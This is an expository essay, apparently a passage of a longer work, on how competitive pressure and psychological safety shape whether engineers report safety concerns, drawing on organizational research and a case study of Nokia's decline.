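# How a Culture of Winning Affects Whether Engineers Raise Safety Concerns

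## Speaking up, staying silent and what a culture of winning is

People who build rockets, aircraft, reactors and AI models often notice a fault before the people in charge do. Whether they report it depends on the evidence and on what they expect to happen to themselves and the project if they do. Organizational psychologists have studied this decision for decades in settings such as hospitals and factories. It now also matters at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they compete to release their models first.

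Suppose an engineer doubts a test result two days before a launch. One run in forty gave a reading outside the permitted range. Her team blamed a bad sensor, but she isn't sure the sensor was bad. She can say nothing, mention her doubt to a colleague, or tell her manager. If the manager dismisses it, she can take it to the manager's boss, and then to the board. She can also go outside the company, to a regulator or a journalist. Or she can resign, though the company will learn very little from that unless she explains why.

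Several of these steps may have a reporting channel, a defined route for raising a concern, such as a manager, a hotline, a board committee or a regulator. A formal channel may not protect the people who use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer's safety framework 25% for speak-up culture. The developer's policy let any employee raise concerns, but the framework did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

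### The terms

Researchers call speaking up *voice*. *Speaking Up in Groups*, by Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, defines it as discretionary communication meant to improve how a unit or organization works. "Discretionary" means that the job does not strictly require it, so nobody would notice its absence. Researchers differ over who has to be listening. *Speaking Up in Groups* counts remarks to teammates, while Morrison's later review of the field, summarized in Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, covers only upward communication and leaves out both talk among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. For safety, it matters whether the listener can do anything, so the useful definition of voice is telling a problem, doubt or idea to someone with the power to act on it. By that definition, calling a regulator counts as voice, but confiding in a colleague at the next desk does not.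 *Escalation* is taking a concern past one's own team or manager to someone who can stop or change the work.

*Silence* is knowingly withholding a concern one could have raised. An engineer who says nothing because she saw nothing wrong is not silent in this sense. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, makes the same distinction, noting that employees who make few suggestions may simply have few ideas. This distinction makes silence hard to measure. In the safety experiment *Walking the Plank*, the researchers could watch people speak up, but to identify silence they first had to establish whether a quiet participant had been worried.

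People withhold concerns for at least two reasons. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes "defensive" silence, in which a person expects to suffer for speaking up, from "acquiescent" silence, in which a person would like to speak up but believes it will change nothing. This second belief is called *futility*. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, notes some evidence that futility is a more common reason for silence than fear.

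*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for raising problems, questions or mistakes. The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson gave the idea its current form. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) quotes two nurses from different teams in one hospital. One said that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. The other said, "You get put on trial!" Both nurses worked under the same formal hospital rules, so those rules cannot explain the difference.

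In *How fearless organizations succeed*, Edmondson argues that a psychologically safe team can hold its members to deadlines and high standards, and that its members can disagree bluntly. She rejects the idea, often held by managers, that psychological safety means comfort or going easy on people. She compares it to taking off the brakes, with something else needed to supply the fuel. Psychological safety is also different from closeness. A tight-knit group can make dissent harder, and an engineer whose friends have worked six weekends in a row to make a launch date may find it very hard to question that date.

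Psychological safety also does nothing, by itself, about futility. A manager can thank the engineer warmly, mean it, and launch on schedule.

### A simple model of the decision

In CERN's *The voice/silence calculator* (2023), Laure Esteveny, then ombud at the European particle physics laboratory, describes how staff weigh, partly without noticing, whether to raise a concern. Speaking up might benefit the organization later, while staying silent is certain to benefit the staff member immediately. People who came to her said they held back because they feared for their careers or working relationships, or felt that speaking up would be pointless.

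A slightly more explicit version has three terms. A person speaks when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, *H* is the harm avoided if it does, and *C* is the expected personal cost. All three are the person's own estimates, and *H* counts harm to strangers only as far as the person cares about it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer puts the chance that the fault is real at 10%, and the damage from a real fault at 1,000 points on a scale of how much things matter to her. Then *H* is 100. She thinks her manager has a 20% chance of getting the launch postponed, so the expected benefit of speaking is 20. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that the manager will see her as an obstacle, a loss she puts at 50 points, so *C* is 15. Since 20 exceeds 15, she speaks. The table changes one term at a time.

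| Invented case | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | *C* | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 100 | 20 | 15 | Speaks |
| Chance of being marked down rises from 30% to 50% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 25 | Stays silent |
| Launch date becomes harder to move | 10% | 100 | 10 | 15 | Stays silent |
| She halves her estimate that the fault is real | 20% | 50 | 10 | 15 | Stays silent |

In each of the last three rows, an observer would see a launch with no objection from the engineer, but the remedies have little in common. Protection from retaliation lowers *C*, which makes almost no difference if *p* is already close to zero, however large the harm.

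Small changes can also add up. If only *p* falls to 17%, only *H* falls to 90, or only *C* rises to 16, she still speaks up. If all three happen together, the benefit falls to 15.3, below the cost of 16, and she stays silent. An investigator would then find no single change that was enough to silence her.

The model also applies to her other options. Suppose going over her manager's head has a 35% chance of working but a downside of 40 points. The benefit is 35, so she won't do it. Telling a colleague has a downside of 1 point and perhaps a 3% chance of changing anything, because the colleague might pass the worry on. At the starting point, telling the manager is the best option, with a surplus of 5. If the downside of telling the manager rises to 25, as in the table, telling a colleague becomes the best option left. Many people can then end up knowing about a fault that nobody has reported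 to anyone able to stop the launch.

The formula leaves out duty, among other things. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013) reported research in which people spoke up most when they felt both safe and obliged to do so. A sense of obligation gives silence a downside too, which one can subtract from *C*. The personal cost can also be negative. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* notes that speaking up generally goes with good career outcomes, though in some circumstances it lowers a person's standing or performance ratings.

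People can also voice a concern only partly. Psych Safety's *Calculus of Voice*, a guide for practitioners, notes that people often soften a message or change it to please the listener. The engineer might ask, "Are we happy with the sensor data?" and drop the matter after a nod. She will remember raising a concern that her manager may not remember hearing.

The more serious objection is that much silence involves no weighing. Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño and Edmondson made this case in a 2009 paper that Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear* summarizes. When fear is strong and time is short, they argue, people freeze without choosing to. When fear is strong but there is time to think, or fear is mild but time is short, people quickly apply a rule they already hold about contradicting the boss. After enough such episodes, they keep quiet out of habit, even when nothing new has frightened them.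 Deliberate calculation fits cases where fear is mild and there is time to think, and the paper allows that it may describe whistleblowing and the raising of major issues. An engineer with two days and a spreadsheet is roughly in that position, but she no longer is when a vice president looks around the table in a review meeting and says "No objections?" The formula is therefore more useful for sorting reasons than for describing what someone thinks in such a meeting.

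### What a culture of winning looks like

A *culture of winning* is a set of shared norms and rewards that make beating rivals, or shipping first, the main measure of good work. A similar concept in organizational research is "market culture", one of four types in a widely used survey. *Validation of the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument* describes that type as concerned largely with competitiveness and winning. The term "culture of winning" can't help explain an accident if people apply it only afterward, so it needs signs that an outsider could check beforehand.

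The easiest sign of a culture of winning to spot is ranking, either of the company's products against competitors' or of its employees against each other. Another is the launch race, in which managers set or move a release date because of what a rival is about to do, and testing has to fit into the time that remains. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged this danger in its charter, which warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

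Pay matters when it depends on what the company is worth. The same paper on collaboration notes multibillion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages at the leading AI companies. An employee who holds shares loses money if a delay lowers the valuation, and so does everyone she works with. It also matters whether people at the all-hands meeting thank the team that shipped early or the one that found the fault. Companies also differ in when people mention competitors, which may be during strategy discussions or in every argument about a deadline.

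None of these signs is damning alone, since nearly every company has competitors and plenty of good engineering happens under a deadline. Winning is the main measure if it usually takes priority when it conflicts with another one. If engineers who ship on time with a known doubt regularly do better than those who ship late with no doubts, their colleagues will learn from that, whatever the company's stated values are.

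### Four routes from the culture to the decision

Such a culture could act on each term of the formula, and it could add a term of its own.

A culture of winning can make it riskier for engineers to speak up. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluations and promotions among the management practices that researchers associate with silence. This can easily happen where staff think of themselves as a team with an opponent. Even without threats from managers, Morrison and colleagues observe, a group's beliefs about speaking up can form around one remembered occasion when a member spoke up and was told off. Where pay follows the share price, speaking up has a personal cost even if every manager behaves impeccably.

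A culture of winning can make engineers' concerns less likely to be heard. Once the company has announced a date, and a rival has announced an earlier one, the manager who receives an engineer's doubt may have no real power to act on it. When suggestions routinely get no response, each unanswered warning makes the next one look more like a waste of effort. Inviting staff to raise concerns does not fix this unless they also see that reports sometimes change a date.

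A culture of winning can make the danger look smaller. The engineer's 10% was a judgment, and it can fall after three launches with odd readings go well, or after a competitor ships something similar and nothing happens. *Normalization of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary because earlier ones did no visible harm, and a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to accept them. An engineer who has stopped worrying is not withholding anything, so by the definition above she isn't silent. A survey that asks employees whether they have kept a concern to themselves will miss her, and she won't call a hotline.

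Finally, staff may come to believe that slowing down would itself do harm, because a more careless rival would get there first or because patients are waiting for the device. The formula becomes *p* × (*H* − *D*) > *C*, where *D* is the harm that a delay would cause. In the invented example, any *D* above 25 points is enough to keep the engineer quiet. The sense of duty that would have led her to speak up now leads her to stay silent. Promising her that nobody will retaliate doesn't help, because she isn't staying silent out of fear.

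This belief is harder to judge than the others because it is sometimes true. Keeping a safer aircraft on the ground leads to more deaths if people fly in the older one meanwhile. But every competitor can make the same argument, and each can regard the others as careless. A reasonable check is to ask the people who make the argument whether they can describe a test result that would lead them to stop anyway.

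### When competition could encourage reporting

Competition need not push people toward silence, though everything above assumes it does. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, thought that fear of losing to competitors kept employees alert to bad news. *Andy Grove on the Right Kind of Fear* (Batista, 2022) describes both this view and his equally firm belief that fear of punishment for bringing bad news is "poison". The title of Lebel's paper *Overcoming the fear factor* (2016) is consistent with Grove's views, since it states that perceptions of supervisor openness "lead employees to speak up when fearing external threat".

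Under the formula, this could work when a fault would destroy the rocket on live television or send customers to a rival within a week. The manager then wants to know about the fault as much as the engineer wants to report it, so the engineer is more likely to be heard and may get credit for saving the launch. With *p* at 40% and *C* at 5, speaking up is an easy decision for the engineer.

That holds only if the failure would make the company lose the race. It has to hurt the company soon enough to matter to the people deciding, and others have to be able to trace the damage to the fault. Many of the most serious hazards don't meet those conditions. A defect may cause trouble only once in a hundred thousand uses, hurt people who are not customers, or be present in every competitor's product too. So competition should give engineers the most reason to report faults that would spoil launch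 day, and the least reason to report rare or delayed ones that harm people outside the company.

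## What studies have found about who speaks up

Researchers can't observe an engineer's private estimates of *p* and *C*, so they have surveyed teams, interviewed employees and, less often, watched people decide whether to mention a hazard. Much of this work comes from hospitals, offices and factories, where the problem people don't mention is more likely to be a drug error or an incompetent boss than a launch that may be unsafe.

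### Why better-led units reported more errors

In the early 1990s Edmondson joined a study of drug errors in hospitals. Medical investigators counted the errors, and she surveyed the staff. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

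Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The hospital's records will show 16 errors in the first unit and 9 in the second, so the second will look much safer even though it makes 50% more errors.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there described being made to feel "like a two-year-old" after an error. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson attributed the differences to small work groups of 4 to 20 people rather than to the culture of the whole hospital.

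Eight units is a very small sample, and the well-liked managers may have run units with sicker patients or more complicated drugs. The result is still a good reason to distrust a low count of reports. If a company's engineers file no safety reports in the month before a launch, the product may be sound, or the engineers may have given up reporting. To tell which, the company needs a measure of faults that doesn't depend on reports, such as an outside inspection.

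### What the standard survey measures

Edmondson tested the idea on a larger scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She sent a survey to 496 people, and 427 of them, from 51 teams, completed it. She measured psychological safety by having them rate seven statements from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One was "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and another was that members can bring up problems and tough issues. The other five were about whether the team holds mistakes against people, rejects those who are different, makes it hard to ask for help, has anyone who would deliberately undermine a colleague, and values its members' skills.

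Only one of the seven statements is directly about raising problems, and all seven are about the respondent's own team. An engineer could give her team the highest score and still expect trouble from a vice president two levels up, so a good score is weak evidence that people will take concerns above their team.

Edmondson compared the psychological safety scores with what she called learning behavior, which includes seeking feedback, discussing errors and speaking up to test assumptions. When team members rated their own learning behavior, its correlation with psychological safety was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When managers outside the team who received its work rated that behavior, the correlation was 0.60.

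The difference illustrates a weakness of most research in this field. People who like their team may rate everything about it highly, so their answers on two topics can be correlated even when the underlying facts aren't. Outside raters remove some of this effect. Psychological safety still accounted for about a third of the variation in how outsiders rated the teams' learning.

Edmondson expected people to admit errors if they believed that their team would not reject them and could make good use of the information. The second belief is close to the opposite of futility, and she tested it by measuring members' confidence in their team's ability to do its work. When members rated their own learning, adding this confidence to psychological safety did not detectably improve the prediction of learning, but it did when outsiders rated it. Neither result is much evidence about futility in the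 engineer's situation, because she may be entirely confident that her team can launch on time and for that very reason doubt that anyone will agree to a delay.

The survey also confirmed that these beliefs vary between teams. Differences between teams within this one company accounted for about 39% of the variation in individuals' answers on psychological safety. A company-wide average would hide a team in which nobody dares to speak up, and that team could be doing safety-critical work such as testing brakes.

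Because Edmondson surveyed everyone at roughly the same time, she could not show that psychological safety caused the learning. She thought the two probably reinforce each other, since people who speak up without being punished feel safer afterward. She also cautioned against generalizing from one company. In one interview there that bears on ambitious deadlines and goals, a member of a product development team described colleagues who wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it, because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped".

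### The reasons people give for silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about raising problems to their superiors. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked.

We can't infer from those figures how common silence is among engineers, because the interviewees were part-time MBA students, many working in finance or consulting, who had volunteered for a study of when people speak to those above them. The topic they most often avoided was the poor performance of a boss or colleague. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave for staying silent, and most gave more than one.

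| Reason for staying silent | Interviewees who gave it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see or label them negatively | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship | 11 |
| It would change nothing | 10 |
| They would face retaliation or punishment | 9 |
| It would harm someone else | 8 |

Only one more person gave each reason than gave the next, so the order means very little. SIOP's observation that futility may be a more common reason than fear fits these numbers only if fear means fear of retaliation. If it includes fear of a bad reputation or a damaged friendship, fear is well ahead. The distinction matters to companies because a rule against retaliation can forbid managers to fire an employee or block her promotion, but it can't stop colleagues from thinking of her as a complainer.

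Milliken and colleagues suggest, in a part of their argument they call speculative, that people trust a colleague labeled a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions. She may then find it harder to get cooperation, and her work and career may suffer. In the formula, the label raises *C* now and lowers *p* for every later warning, because people discount what a troublemaker tells them.

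That gives staff a reason to limit how often they raise concerns. "We have to be careful about the battles we choose to fight," said one interviewee, who had seen people get bad assignments after falling out of favor. An engineer who sees a 10% chance that a part is faulty might sensibly stay quiet and save her credibility for something worse. But if ten engineers on the same project each stay quiet about a different part, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one part is faulty is about 65%.

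People also learn to be silent from what happens to others. Of the 34 interviewees who had held something back, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One woman in financial services had heard how her boss dismissed someone else's complaint, and concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and make her look bad. Detert and Edmondson call such beliefs "taken-for-granted rules of self-censorship" in the title of their 2011 paper. A person who follows such a rule may never find out whether it is true of her current boss.

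Junior staff have more reason to follow such rules. Thirteen of the 40 interviewees mentioned their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. Ambition may matter too. Reviewing earlier research, Milliken and colleagues note that employees seem most likely to filter what they tell their superiors when they want promotion and don't trust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent. If that is right, a company full of ambitious people needs trustworthy supervisors more than most do.

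### How strong the relationship is

The meta-analysis *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled results from 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.31 with voice, or speaking up, based on eight samples with 4,758 people. Its correlation with learning behavior among individuals was 0.62.

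A correlation of 0.31 is real but modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average psychological safety speak up more than average, compared with about 40% of those with below-average safety. Many people therefore speak up without feeling safe, or feel safe and say little.

In the pooled studies, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with task performance when studies measured performance by someone's opinion, but only 0.07 when they used objective measures, such as financial results. The correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones. Strong results may be easier to publish, in which case the published literature overstates the link between psychological safety and performance.

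The problem seems smaller for voice. Frazier and colleagues classed voice among "citizenship behaviors", meaning helpful acts beyond the job description. For the whole class, the link with feeling safe was 0.35 in published studies and 0.26 in unpublished ones, and it made no clear difference whether the same person supplied both ratings. The link between feeling safe and speaking up is therefore fairly reliable. The evidence that it leads to better results is much weaker, at least where researchers measured the results objectively. For an engineer's warning, the objective result would be whether anyone fixed the fault.

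### Warnings and suggestions

Frazier and colleagues counted as voice only suggestions for improving how people work, such as a proposal for a better test bench. Researchers call this *promotive* voice. Telling a manager that the last test result may be wrong is *prohibitive* voice, which is meant to stop something harmful.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) found that suggestions and warnings relate differently to psychological safety and several other factors, including how open leaders are and how responsible people feel. People who make more suggestions tend to perform better at their jobs, while people who give more warnings tend to perform worse.

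The second result has several possible explanations. Managers may mark down people who bring them problems, people who do their jobs badly may complain more, or people on troubled projects may have more to warn about and also get worse results. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and colleagues can't easily tell either. If they see that people who give warnings get poor reviews, they may keep their own doubts to themselves even where managers have punished nobody. The finding also means that the general link between speaking up and good career outcomes may hold mainly for suggestions, not warnings.

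Giving a warning also makes the speaker more anxious, whereas making a suggestion makes them prouder, according to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field. This anxiety is a part of *C* that exists before the manager reacts.

A sense of responsibility may help offset these drawbacks. Chamberlin and colleagues found that, among job attitudes and perceptions, feeling responsible was by far the most important predictor of voice in general. This fits the research on obligation that HKUST reported, and it suggests that projects are vulnerable when so many teams share a component that each can assume another is checking it.

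### Why removing fear may not produce reports

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that people who speak up more tend to withhold only slightly less. In its meta-analysis, the correlation between voice and silence was −0.15. Assuming bell curves, about 45% of the people who speak up more than average also withhold more than average. Many researchers had treated silence as simply the absence of voice, so that anything that reduced one would increase the other. The paper tested this assumption with the meta-analysis and a six-month study that surveyed people repeatedly.

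A person either raises a particular concern or doesn't, but across many concerns, one person can show both more voice and more silence than another. Over a month, for example, an engineer might raise ten concerns and keep quiet about three, while a colleague raises one and keeps quiet about none.

Sherf and colleagues argue that the two behaviors come from different motivational systems. Speaking up is an attempt to achieve something, so it should depend mostly on whether a person expects to have an impact. Withholding is an attempt to avoid harm to oneself, so it should depend mostly on psychological safety. They count warnings as attempts to achieve something too, because the speaker takes a personal risk to protect the group. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, gives these results from the 162 papers in the meta-analysis:

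| Behavior | Share of explained variation due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variation that the researchers' predictors could explain, which is only part of the variation between people, but the contrast is still large. The six-month study found the same pattern. People's beliefs about impact and safety predicted how much they later spoke up or held back, but this behavior did not predict their later beliefs. That result favors the view that beliefs drive behavior and gives no support to the loop that Edmondson proposed, at least over periods of a month. The study was not an experiment, however, so something else, such as a new manager, could have changed both the beliefs and the behavior.

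A company may therefore need two kinds of measures. Protection from punishment and anonymous channels should reduce withholding, but to get more people to speak up, managers probably also have to show that earlier reports changed something. If a company guarantees anonymity but has never delayed a launch over a safety concern, its engineers have less reason to hide their doubts but no added reason to spend an evening writing them up.

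These findings may be compatible with the evidence that futility is a common reason for silence, even though perceived impact accounts for so little of the variation in silence here. A belief can help predict who stays silent only if some people hold it more strongly than others. If nearly everyone in the sample thinks that speaking up is pointless, futility could be the most common reason for silence, and come up often in interviews, yet explain almost nothing about who is silent.

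Results about people's general habits also may not apply to a single decision. In a review meeting two days before launch, an engineer with one doubt either voices it or stays silent. Both *p* and *C* affect that choice, so a manager who wants to hear the doubt has to attend to both.

Withholding concerns may also harm the person who does it. Psych Safety notes that silence was far more strongly related to burnout than speaking up was. A later review of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, *Associations between burnout employee silence and voice*, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combination of more silence and less speaking up. The correlation does not show which comes first. Keeping quiet about a worry may wear people down, or exhausted people may lack the energy for an argument. In the second case, long hours before a deadline would make warnings rarer when there is least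 time left to act on them.

### Watching people face a hazard

Nearly all of this evidence rests on people's descriptions of their own behavior. Someone who sincerely tells a survey that she would object to a dangerous decision may still say nothing when she faces one. *Walking the Plank* instead developed a method, over three studies, that put participants in front of a physical hazard, a plank that might break when someone walked on it. Each participant could either raise a concern or say nothing.

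In a later experiment, described in *Sounds of silence*, participants first did what appeared to be a creativity task, thinking of uses for four blocks of wood and a plank with a maximum load of 30 kg. They then tested ideas that a previous participant had supposedly suggested, including a footbridge, though any adult would exceed the plank's limit. The researchers varied how noticeable the hazard was, what responsibilities participants had, and whether they were encouraged to speak up. A computer randomly assigned the first two conditions, and the encouragement alternated between time slots on a fixed schedule.

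Because the researchers controlled these conditions, a difference in how often people spoke up could be evidence of cause and effect, which a survey taken at one time can't provide. But the setup was less realistic, and objecting to the footbridge was probably easier than objecting to a launch. The participants had no career at stake and no colleagues who had worked weekends on the footbridge. They could also point to a printed limit, whereas an engineer with one odd sensor reading has to argue that there is a danger at all.

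Field research on safety concerns points to similar influences. Noort (2019) describes two earlier reviews, particularly relevant to healthcare, which found that employees hesitate to raise such concerns. Whether they speak up depends partly on their leaders and working relationships, and partly on how responsible they feel and how they weigh effectiveness against personal safety. Effectiveness and personal safety correspond closely to *p* and *C*, so people seem to do at least some of this weighing even when the concern is about physical harm.

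### When people speak and nobody acts

The same reviews found that raising a concern can prevent physical harm, for instance by getting an error corrected. But someone has to correct the error, and most of the research above doesn't cover what happens after the employee speaks.

Some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had already spoken up. A man at an electronics firm said that he and his colleagues were frustrated by a faulty part of a system, "but nobody in Texas is responding". Another, in the entertainment industry, thought the problem was less his ability to communicate than his superiors' inability to hear. "If they are not hearing," he asked, "how hard do you push?" It is not clear that making it safer to speak would have helped these men.

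Listening deserves as much attention as speaking. Suppose an engineer who notices a serious fault has a 50% chance of reporting it, and her manager has a 20% chance of acting on a report. The company then deals with 10% of the serious faults its engineers notice. If a campaign to encourage speaking up raises the chance of reporting to 80%, the company deals with 16%. If the manager's chance of acting rises to 50% instead, it deals with 25%.

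The second change also encourages engineers to report. When they judge *p*, they are estimating how likely the manager is to act, so each warning that leads to a fix gives others a reason to report. The first change can discourage reporting. If the campaign brings in many more reports and managers still act on only one in five, far more engineers will learn from experience that reporting was a waste of time.

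Listening is harder when the warning is faint, or "muted", the word used in the full title of *Sounds of silence*. A hurried manager can truthfully answer yes to the engineer's vague question about the sensor data, but he would learn more by asking her what reading would make her want to postpone the launch.

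## What competition does to the reporting of bad news

Some organizations with no rivals also have frightened engineers and managers who won't listen. Evidence that competition causes silence must therefore show that it suppresses warnings beyond what bad management does alone. The ideal test would put the same managers under strong and weak competition and count the warnings that reach them. Companies would probably not agree to this, but former Nokia staff have described in unusual detail how bad news failed to reach top managers while the company was losing to Apple.

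### Fear at two levels in Nokia

At the end of 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, half of the smartphones sold in the world were Nokias. By the fall of 2010 Nokia still had no phone to match the iPhone, and it replaced its chief executive. Microsoft acquired its phone business in 2013. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, drew on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to explain what went wrong. Nokia's slow software could ruin the company but wouldn't injure anyone.

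Nokia's leaders saw the threat from the iPhone early. They had good specifications for it about a year before it came out, and a manager who worked closely with the chief executive recalled that touch screens came up in every executive meeting. The leaders feared investors as well as Apple and Google. One of them said that anyone who missed the quarterly targets would be "a former [executive] very fast".

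Middle managers mostly feared people inside Nokia. Interviewees remembered the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of their colleagues. An executive vice president once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. During reorganizations, people had to reapply for their jobs. Middle managers were also wary of one another, because anyone who criticized another unit in front of the chief executive could expect the same in return.

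Few of the middle managers were much afraid of Apple. Several had thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection at the time. Their bosses encouraged this confidence by playing down Apple and Google in public, and told people who asked critical questions to focus on implementation. Middle managers therefore experienced the competition as a series of demands from above, with little of the information that explained them.

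### How the schedule stayed optimistic

Most of the phones ran on Symbian, an aging operating system that was hard to adapt. Top managers wanted new models quickly, and software managers often promised dates they privately doubted. One recalled that in a meeting about an "insanely optimistic" deadline for a critical subproject, the thought of challenging the top managers "made my heart race, and then I just kept quiet".

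Other managers hid delays more deliberately. One software unit expected to be late but thought another unit would be too, so it waited for the other to admit its delay first and then asked for six more weeks. If both units wait like this, top managers hear about neither delay until one unit can no longer hide its own. Another manager remembered a supervisor's instructions to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better. This manager and his colleagues had openly discussed whether to tell top managers about problems, and concluded, "It won't make things any better."

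A top manager at Nokia said that phones came out one or two years late, but in conversations they were always one or two months from completion. This ruled out larger repairs, because a six-month improvement looks absurd when people think the phone is nearly ready, even if the phone is really eighteen months away and the improvement would be sensible. When Nokia launched the N97 in 2009 to displace the iPhone, one top manager considered its quality a "total fiasco", and another said the problems came as a surprise.

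Competition for resources was a cause as well as fear. A middle manager explained that teams could win resources by promising a product earlier. A software executive lost responsibilities after telling top managers that their plans weren't feasible, because there was "always some lunatic who promised" to carry them out. Suppose five teams bid for a project that will take 18 months. Four say 18 months and one says 12. If executives in a hurry pick the fastest bid, they get the worst forecast, even though four of the five teams told the truth. This can happen even if nobody is afraid, and encouraging people to speak up does not prevent it.

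Being safe from punishment was not enough either. One software leader had worked at Nokia for over 15 years, earned millions of euros and often confronted top managers directly, so his *C* in the formula was low. But a colleague said he was "completely sidelined", so his *p* was low too.

### Competition or bad management?

Some of Nokia's trouble began before the iPhone. One manager recalled talking with colleagues about fear and reduced trust as far back as the late 1990s. The threat from Apple made top managers' demands more urgent and optimistic answers more welcome, but people at Nokia were already reluctant to report bad news.

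Vuori and Huy also blame top managers' poor understanding of software, which left them dependent on what their staff told them. They contrast Nokia with Apple, where Steve Jobs worried about Google and frightened his own managers but knew the product well enough that they couldn't mislead him about it. The comparison is speculative, but if it is right, a frightening boss in a competitive industry can still be well informed, provided he can inspect the work himself.

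The interviews took place between late 2012 and early 2014, when everyone knew the outcome. People looking back on a failure may prefer to remember being afraid rather than being wrong. To limit this problem, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and checked their accounts against documents. They showed their explanation to 23 informants, of whom 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 people who had been managers at Nokia in those years. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main findings. The study also covers a single company, with no similar one for comparison.

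Vuori and Huy tentatively suggest that Nokia's middle managers might have been more honest if they had feared Apple directly, which is close to Andy Grove's view that fear of competitors keeps employees alert. They also expect more honest reporting on flight decks and in emergency wards, where miscommunication causes immediate harm. But a rare defect is more like Nokia's software, because months may pass before anyone discovers that a reassuring report was wrong.

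Top managers' fear may also be easier to manage than it looks. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022), a follow-up study of Nokia's move from phones to network equipment, describes how other groups in the company helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to the options they faced.

### When colleagues are the opponents

One Nokia manager said that people who refused an unreasonable pace would be "labeled as a loser". *Development and Validation of the Masculinity Contest Culture Scale* (Glick, Berdahl and Alonso, 2018) presents a questionnaire for measuring workplaces where people have to keep proving their toughness. Respondents say how far they agree with 20 statements about workplace norms, each beginning "In my work environment". The statements cover four dimensions. The last column below is an inference about safety warnings,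 which the scale does not measure.

| Dimension | The norm | What it could do to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Show no weakness | People hide doubts and softer emotions | "I'm not sure about this reading" sounds like an admission of weakness |
| Strength and stamina | People admire physical strength and endurance | Asking for more time looks like failing to keep up |
| Put work first | Family and rest should not interfere with work | Tired people keep testing, and miss things |
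| Dog eat dog | Colleagues are rivals, and trusting them is risky | A colleague may use an admitted fault against the person who found it |

*Work as a Masculinity Contest* (Berdahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), the introduction to the journal issue that included the scale, links such cultures to toxic leadership, bullying and harassment. It also links them to burnout, lower well-being and less dedication to the organization, for men as well as women. The direction of cause is uncertain, since bullying bosses could create such a culture as easily as result from it.

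More direct evidence about silence comes from research on sexism. Catalyst's *Masculine Anxiety and Interrupting Sexism at Work* describes an earlier Catalyst study, which found that a combative culture, together with climates of silence and futility, accounted for a large portion of men's intention to do nothing about sexist behavior. Objecting to a colleague's joke is different from stopping a launch, but both involve interrupting people who would rather carry on.

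The scale measures competition between colleagues, not between companies. A state monopoly could score high on all four dimensions despite having no competitors, and a start-up fighting for survival could score low. Nokia had both kinds of competition, and its middle managers said far more about the competition inside the company.

### Keeping mum about software projects

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the *mum effect*. Mark Keil, an information systems researcher, and his colleagues have studied it in software projects, where executives rely on regular status reports because they can't easily see how much of the work is done.

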